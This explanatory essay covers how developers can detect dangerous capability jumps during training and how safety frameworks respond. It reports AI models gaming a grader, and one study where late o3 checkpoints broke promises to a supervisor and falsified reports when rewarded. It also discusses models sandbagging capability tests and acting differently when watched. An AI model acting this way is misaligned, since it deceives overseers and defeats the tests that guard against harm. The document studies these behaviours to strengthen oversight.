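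An early alarm may not leave enough time for testing. Under the 1.19 rule from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the alarm for an ability that appears on day 50 comes eight days earlier, so a two-week test battery would finish too late. A battery started at the alarm also tests the checkpoint from day 42, which doesn't have the ability yet. The testers could then correctly report that this checkpoint is harmless after the current one has become dangerous.

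The team would do better to spend the eight days preparing. It can book experts, set up the tools and run the quick tests on every new checkpoint, then begin the full battery with the first checkpoint on which the quick-test scores change. If the battery is ready by then, *d* may also be shorter than two weeks.

Pausing training to wait for test results loses no progress, because the run can resume from its latest checkpoint, and the idle machines can prepare copies of the model for testing. However, a two-week pause would lengthen the hypothetical run by 14 percent, and a two-day pause by 2 percent. A developer could therefore pause for two days of automatic tests after every serious alarm, and reserve the two-week pause for cases where the results are worrying.

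Pausing training to wait for test results makes most sense when the model might reach the dangerous level before they arrive. Suppose its score on a fixed set of problems is 20 points below the criterion and rising by 2 points a day. It would reach the criterion in ten days, so a two-week set of tests is too slow unless training stops. If the score were 40 points below, the same rate would leave 20 days, and training could continue. Scores on long tasks rise faster near the onset, as in the earlier 50-step example, so this calculation should start from the success rate per step.

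A developer also has less reason to stop training during testing if the weights are already protected by the security and access controls required for the dangerous level. The Forum says that some developers set up safeguards in advance that are strong enough for any plausible test result, and carry out the detailed assessment alongside limited deployment. If a test confirms a dangerous ability during training, the Forum suggests tightening security for the rest of the run, narrowing access, and adding further technical safeguards before anyone uses the model internally.

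### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

The Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. One reason is that a raw checkpoint only continues text and hasn't learned to follow instructions. Light fine-tuning on ordinary instructions mostly fixes this and takes little computation, since 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. The examples should not teach the model to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal looks like inability in a capability test.

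Another reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers typically keep it fairly high for much of pretraining and lower it towards the end. While it is high, the weights keep overshooting the low points of the loss, so the checkpoint performs worse than it would after a short period of smaller steps. To correct for this, the developer can train a copy of the checkpoint separately, lowering its learning rate to nearly zero, while the main run continues.

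That remedy takes the most compute. If the decay takes 5 percent as many tokens as the run has processed so far, a copy made on day 50 needs 250 billion tokens. This would occupy all the machines for two and a half days, or a tenth of them for 25 days. That is too much for every checkpoint, but reasonable for the few that undergo the fuller tests. The finished copy will have a lower loss than the main run, so the monitor must not compare the copy's loss on each slice with a baseline from the main run's checkpoints.

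Tools also affect test results. For its automated biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model tools and software for working as an agent, and mostly let it reason at length before answering. Staff read failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to address the causes. This mainly requires skilled labour, though much of the work carries over from one checkpoint to the next. A base model that has never used tools will need some fine-tuning before they help.

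Changing the test procedure partway through a run makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. If the team finds a better prompt on day 60, the score may jump even though the model has hardly changed. Running the new prompt on an older checkpoint as well would show how much of the jump came from the prompt.

### Fine-tuning to see an ability early

Besides correcting a low score, fine-tuning can forecast abilities that a model does not yet show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. After fine-tuning on practice questions for the task, they began to improve at a higher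 loss, which means earlier in training or in a weaker model. With more practice questions, improvement began at a still higher loss.

Snell and colleagues described the score as flat up to the point of emergence and rising in a straight line after it:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E_D - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E_D = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *E*<sub>D</sub> is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on *D* examples. The other letters are constants to fit. The researchers fine-tuned many copies with different values of *D* and fitted the curve to the results. They then extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

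They fitted the formula only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the larger models to check it. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point. They also held back the later checkpoints to measure how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the models that first succeeded had taken 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a test of common sense.

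If these ratios held within a single run, a developer could predict a day-50 onset at some point between day 12 and day 26, long before an internal alarm on day 42. But the predicted date would be imprecise. In the invented run, the loss is 0.1 nats above its day-50 value as early as day 27, and would not be 0.1 nats below it until day 105, after the run has ended. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but a forecast that was off by nearly that much would be of little use for scheduling tests.

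The method also needs training examples of the ability. For a dangerous ability, this means assembling hazardous material and producing copies of the model that are more dangerous than the original. Both the material and the copies need protection. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. On a harder programming benchmark, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, but the largest has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

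It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. Snell and colleagues leave this open, and so does a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens circuits the model already has. It also lists as unsolved the problem of predicting what fine-tuning or prompting could bring out. A monitor can check a particular case by fine-tuning a much earlier checkpoint on the same examples. If the earlier checkpoint improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

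The distinction matters less to a developer worried about theft, because a thief can fine-tune the weights too. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce the ability, the developer should protect the checkpoint as though the ability were already present.

The evidence for the forecasting formula comes from 2023 models on tasks that current models can do easily, and no published study appears to have tested it on newer models. Whether or not the formula holds for them, a monitor should test a fine-tuned copy as well as the raw checkpoint.

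### Testing during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a monitor can't use pretraining loss to decide when to test, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. The natural replacement is the model's success rate on its training tasks, which the developer already records. The monitor should track each group of related tasks separately, because an average over thousands of tasks can hide a jump in one group, just as the average loss does. It should also keep some tasks out of training, because a model can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the average falls whenever the developer adds harder tasks.

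Some warning is available before this stage begins. A success that is still rare can quickly become common once training rewards it. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 tries on average will nearly always fail a test that allows one try, but it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once if given 1,000. Sampling many answers from the last pretraining checkpoint can therefore uncover abilities that reinforcement learning might soon make reliable, at least for tasks that software can score.

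In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to build capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. Observing ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

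The researchers therefore gave copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer or the users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is how often a behaviour occurs when the grader is supposed to favour it, and *R*<sub>2</sub> how often it occurs when the grader is supposed to oppose it, the influence of the grader is

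$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The logarithms keep the measure from levelling off when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. To test the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, the users or the developer. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom a model had been trained to please.

Across the o3 run, the grader's influence on coding style grew, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and weaker and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues then tried something closer to a safety problem, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise:

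| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Judged only by its 9 percent result, the late checkpoint would have seemed more honest than the early one.

This is a disposition rather than a dangerous capability, and four checkpoints are too few to tell whether it grew gradually or in a jump. But the study shows that detailed experiments on unfinished models from a large company's own run are feasible. The coding-style comparison used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. At about 20 million tokens each, fine-tuning them took about 3 billion tokens, which the invented run would process in about 40 minutes. Running the copies on the coding tasks took additional compute. A model may also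 behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### What developers report about their snapshots

System cards from 2026 show that at least one leading developer, Anthropic, tests models before training ends. It ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score on each test. This makes sense for estimating how capable the model could be, since a single snapshot may do badly on a test by chance. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review covered whether the model might damage internal systems, so it checked behaviour more than ability.

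The expert trials took too long to run on the final snapshot, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It then compared automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the finished one. This is a practical way to deal with slow tests, but two snapshots with similar automated scores might still differ in how much they help people. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than the older Opus 4.6 (0.81 against 0.79, and 0.94 against 0.91), but people working with it made a third fewer critical errors.

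The human results are noisy too. Participants with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, although they had an extra day. A third automated test, on virology questions with images, did clearly separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. A developer who wants to compare an old snapshot with a new one should therefore use several tests and avoid any on which the old snapshot already scores close to the maximum.

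Anthropic also acknowledges that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Monitors should allow for such mistakes when a score is just below a level of concern.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, that it generally evaluates several snapshots throughout training. It bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may leave out trials with human participants.

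The same card is inconsistent about which snapshots Anthropic tested. Its summary says that all the evaluations in the risk section used the final snapshot. The biology part says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals had lowered the final snapshot's scores. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. An outside evaluator should ask for a list showing each result's snapshot, that snapshot's position in training, and the prompts, tools and fine-tuning used in the test.

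Anthropic has also checked partly trained snapshots for deliberate underperformance. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes that model's system card on the method. Another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, some of them from two unfinished snapshots. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would hold back without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning, but Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of more capable models.

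In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also questions whether the whole approach would give advance warning. In one exercise he discusses, teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold such models back, and is not convinced these tests would catch the change beforehand.

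A jump in capability could come from better prompting or tools, without any further training. No schedule of checkpoint tests would detect it, because the weights would not have changed. However, a developer who has kept the old checkpoints can retest them whenever a better elicitation method appears.

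## Connecting alarms to the thresholds in safety frameworks

An alarm during training protects people only if someone is required to act on it. Developers set out such duties in their safety frameworks. METR says evaluations under these frameworks typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment, but the current frameworks from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contain few firm commitments about the training period.

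### Google: full assessment before release

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has two kinds of capability threshold. Critical capability levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Tracked capability levels, new in this version, are lower and mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One tracked level concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other concerns a model that understands its situation and evades oversight well enough that it might undermine human control.

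Google promises a full assessment of a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment". For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have changed materially "upon the completion of a post-training run". It also says it manages risk on various checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify an interval or any point in pretraining.

Google still uses the early-warning tests and alert thresholds from version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February 2025. An alert threshold still flags that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. For this, Google can now draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. It may still test more often, or move the alert threshold, if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate.

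However, version 3.1 drops two passages from 2025. In one, Google said it intended to assess the likelihood of new capabilities "before and during training" where appropriate. In the other, it said its response to an alert might include "putting deployment or further development on hold". The corresponding passage in version 3.1 doesn't mention a hold.

An alarm during training would matter most for security. Once a model reaches a critical capability level for weapons or cyberattacks, Google considers further development acceptable only if the weights are adequately protected. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

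### Anthropic: from compute triggers to periodic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by the equivalent of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order an assessment. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

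Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and neither trigger appears in the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That deadline doesn't apply to an internal model whose new ability is in biology.

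The policy doesn't require Anthropic to test models at any particular point during training, though Anthropic's system cards show that it does test unfinished snapshots.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors, and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

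### OpenAI: an exception for forecast danger

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) distinguishes High from Critical capability. A model with High capability needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

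Every covered OpenAI model goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial with experts. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint for this process only "if justified by our forecasts and threat models".

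The provisions for Critical models became relevant in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Partly for this reason and partly because of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, while some Astra training continued under the strictest security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

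The case shows that a developer can find evidence of a critical ability before release and slow down because of it. But OpenAI's August announcement doesn't identify the test that first raised the concern or the date the ability appeared, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI took days or months to find it.

OpenAI has since proposed rules that apply during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and any of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These guidelines would cover reinforcement learning,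 when pretraining loss is no longer informative, but not pretraining itself.

### What European and Californian rules add

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests during training. Developers who sign it commit to lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. They must complete the full risk assessment before they put the model on the EU market.

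California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require testing at any particular point in a training run.

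OpenAI addresses these obligations in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A 100-day training run could start and finish between two reviews.

### When each rule would notice

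Suppose that a dangerous ability appears on day 55 of the invented run, that no alarm is in use, and that the developer does only what the text requires:

| Rule | Next required test | Time the ability goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute (Anthropic's former trigger), last test on day 25 | Day 100 | 45 days |
| Google, version 3.1 | After a post-training run or before first external deployment | More than 45 days |
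| OpenAI, version 2 | Before deployment, unless forecasts justified testing a checkpoint | Probably more than 45 days |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No date set for a checkpoint that nobody uses | No limit |
| A test every 10 days | Day 60 | 5 days |

The first row assumes that effective compute grows in step with the number of tokens. Under the wording of Anthropic's former policy, a sharp rise on the automated tests could have triggered the assessment earlier, but a jump in a skill that those tests didn't measure would have gone unexamined until the next regular assessment.

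A similar problem affects Google's check for material changes, which draws on a model's size, its origin and its performance on general benchmarks. Like the aggregate loss, a general benchmark averages over many skills and can hide a narrow one. Google may add light versions of its early-warning tests, but the framework doesn't require them.

OpenAI's exception for checkpoints depends on someone forecasting the danger. Forecasts based on smooth trends will be least reliable for a sudden jump, so OpenAI may not select a checkpoint when it most needs to.

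### Safety margins that assume gradual growth

An alert threshold has to be low enough that the developer can finish testing and respond before the model reaches the capability threshold. If *C* is the test score that corresponds to the capability threshold and *g* is the number of points the score gains per day, the alert threshold *A* should be no higher than

$$A = C - g\,(s+d+r)$$

Here *s* is the number of days between tests, *d* is the length of a test and *r* is the time needed to tighten security. Suppose the capability threshold is 60 percent and the score rises by half a percentage point a day. If tests are 10 days apart, each test takes two days and tightening security takes eight, the margin is 10 points and the alert threshold is 50 percent.

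Now suppose the score stays near 30 percent, then rises to 80 percent along an S-shaped curve, taking two weeks to go from 10 to 90 percent of that rise. The score then climbs from 50 to 60 percent in 2.6 days. If the developer tests every 10 days, there is only about a one in four chance that a test falls in that window. To get the full 20 days, the developer would have to set the alert threshold at 30.1 percent, which no real test could distinguish from the starting score. Lowering the alert threshold therefore can't solve the problem, and the warning has to come from a different measurement.

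The first version of Anthropic's policy expressed its margin in compute, calling for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer before the dangerous level. Suppose a test on day 10 of the invented run suggests that the model needs at least six times as much compute to become dangerous, which puts the danger on day 60 or later. The next test, on day 40, leaves 20 days to respond. But if the ability arrives in a jump on day 30, the model will already have had it for ten days when that test begins.

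In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that existing techniques couldn't predict such a buffer confidently. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but expected that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The buffer therefore depended on the assumption of smooth improvement, which a hidden jump would violate. Anthropic also reported that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

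### What an alarm should be allowed to do

Existing frameworks have room for alarms from loss slices or precursors. Google lets its alert thresholds draw on "other sources of information", which could include a slice that has departed from its predicted loss. OpenAI could treat the same departure as the forecast that justifies testing a checkpoint, and its Safety Advisory Group could then order a deep dive. The EU code lets developers choose their own trigger points, so they could use an alarm as a trigger alongside dates and amounts of compute.

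An alarm should lead to testing, not to a change in the capability threshold. The loss on a slice can fall even though the model still can't help anyone build a weapon, and a long task can become feasible with little change in the loss.

Using the slice as the threshold would also mean treating a silent alarm as evidence of safety. Suppose an ability has a 20 percent chance of arriving during a run, and its alarm detects 80 percent of onsets but also goes off in 10 percent of runs where the ability never arrives. After an alarm, the chance that the ability will arrive is 67 percent, which is enough to justify a test. If the alarm stays silent throughout the run, there is still a 5 percent chance that the ability is present. If the ability could help someone build a weapon capable of killing many people, few would accept that as a reason to skip testing. Developers should therefore use alarms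 to add tests to the schedule, but never cancel a scheduled test because an alarm stayed silent.

### A model rule for the invented run

A usable rule has to specify in advance what the monitor measures, who responds, and what happens to the run while results are pending. The example below uses the figures from the invented run. Its deadlines and levels are illustrative, and a developer would have to adjust them to its own measurements.

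| Condition | Person responsible and deadline | Action while results are pending |
|---|---|---|
| **Every daily checkpoint:** measure the loss on all 10 million validation tokens, 200 slices and their controls, and run the automatic tests | The head of monitoring records the results within one day | Training continues |
| **Every 10 days:** run the fuller tests, whether or not there has been an alarm | The head of monitoring reports within two days | Training continues |
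| **Alarm:** a slice is more than 4.6 standard errors below its predicted loss after subtracting its control, or a validated precursor alarm goes off | The head of monitoring checks for faults within one day and reports test results from a fine-tuned copy within three | Training continues, and nobody new gets access to the weights |
| **Results late:** a deadline passes, or the score could reach the capability threshold before the tests finish | The training software pauses the run automatically | Training stops until the results arrive |
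| **Alert threshold:** a fine-tuned copy solves 50 percent of the fixed problems, where 60 percent marks the onset | The head of safety stops the run the same day and starts the two-week assessment | The developer protects the weights as though the model had reached the capability threshold |

The head of monitoring should not report to the person responsible for finishing the run on time. To resume training after a run reaches the alert threshold, the developer needs the written agreement of a small group of senior staff, each with a veto, as in OpenAI's guidelines. The group should also read a dissenting report. The last entry in the table borrows from Anthropic's former policy of assuming that a model had passed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

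Suppose a slice alarm goes off on day 52 and the model would reach the onset at checkpoint 60. The head of monitoring finds no fault on day 53 and keeps testing a fine-tuned copy of each new checkpoint. The score rises by about five points a day and reaches 50 percent at checkpoint 58. That result arrives on day 59, and the head of safety stops the run one day before the onset.

One day is enough in this case because the ability can't develop further while training is stopped. The developer can take eight days to tighten security and two weeks to finish the assessment. If the assessment finds the model is still below the capability threshold, training resumes and the run ends on day 114. With the ten-day schedule alone, the test begun on day 60 would have found the ability on day 62, after the developer had already saved checkpoints containing it.

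The rule would work less well for an ability that appears within a day, since the model could pass both the alert and capability thresholds between two checkpoints. The automatic tests would limit how long the ability went unnoticed, but they wouldn't prevent it. During reinforcement learning, the developer would replace the slices with success rates on groups of related tasks and keep the same deadlines.

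### Cost and false alarms

People may object that such a rule would slow training and that staff would learn to ignore it. Measuring the slices takes almost no computation, so nearly all of the added computation comes from the tests, especially from lowering the learning rate on a copy of the checkpoint beforehand. If this step used 5 percent of the tokens processed so far, doing it for every scheduled test from day 10 to day 90 would take as much computation as 22.5 days of the run. Doing it only on days 30, 60 and 90 would take nine days' worth. The other scheduled tests can use lightly fine-tuned copies, though these may somewhat underestimate the model's capabilities.

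Developers have accepted computing overhead of this size when they considered the danger serious. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of model behaviour adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. That system looks for misconduct rather than new abilities, but its response procedure is similar. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false positive.

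Under the model rule, a false slice alarm doesn't by itself stop the training run, but ten in 100 days would take up staff time and some separate machines. The developer should publish the number of false alarms after each run. If staff dismiss most alarms without running the tests, the level is wrong or the slices are poor, and the developer should fix the problem before the next run.

### Who chooses the slices?

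A developer could satisfy the rule by choosing slices that it expects not to trigger an alarm. It could also raise the alarm level once an alarm became inconvenient. Google's framework already allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Such updates are sensible when the original threshold was badly chosen, but they also give the developer a way to avoid acting.

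Developers should fix the slices, baselines and alarm levels before the run. If staff find a mistake during the run, they can add a corrected slice, but they should keep tracking the old one until the end. An outside evaluator could supply some of the slices and keep their contents from the people who train the model. The developer could also include harmless skills whose onsets are easy to establish, then report how many the alarms caught. If the alarms missed most of them, there would be little reason to trust the slices to detect dangerous skills.

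Numeric thresholds matter because a general promise is hard to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. A rule requiring staff to investigate any "significant" departure would have the same weakness.

### Training to the metric

Once the loss on a slice can stop a training run, employees have a reason to influence it. They might filter similar text out of the training data or exclude its tokens from the training objective. Either can keep the loss high while leaving the model other ways to learn the ability. Employees might also accidentally trigger the alarm early by adding similar text.

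One defence is to build two versions of each slice from different documents and let the training team see only one. If both measure the same ability, their losses should move together. If the loss falls on the hidden version but not on the visible one, the visible version has probably stopped measuring the ability fairly. The developer should also avoid training the model against an internal precursor signal, since that could change the signal without preventing the ability.

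The capability tests that follow an alarm have a related weakness, because a model might deliberately perform badly on them. OpenAI's framework suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes this, or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. In the model rule, falling loss on a slice with an unexpectedly flat test score should prompt further investigation, not cancel the alarm.

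### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can judge a developer's monitoring only as far as the developer gives them access. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, for example to protect details of its training methods. It also intends to work towards regular outside reviews by people with no financial interest in the company. These reviewers would see a version of the report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of the report's reasoning. Anthropic calls this an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

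This kind of review would usually come too late to catch a jump while training continues. The reports appear only every three to six months, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one, and a report doesn't have to cover a model that nobody uses yet.

Such reviews are compulsory only in some cases. Anthropic must obtain one when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check doesn't assess whether the procedures worked.

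Outsiders could verify much of the model rule without taking the weights off-site. The developer would give the evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the slices and alarm levels at the start of the run, and of each checkpoint as it was saved. These fingerprints would reveal any later changes. After the run, the evaluator would recompute the losses of randomly chosen checkpoints on the developer's machines and compare them with the recorded losses. If the developer had falsified the results for 10 of the 100 checkpoints, checking five would have a 42 percent chance of exposing this, and checking 20 would have a 90 percent chance.

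This check establishes that the developer reported its measurements honestly and followed its deadlines. To judge whether the slices were worth measuring, the evaluator also needs to see the hazardous questions, the failed test attempts and the alarms that staff dismissed. Developers are most likely to redact these records, so the evaluator and developer have to agree on access before the run begins.
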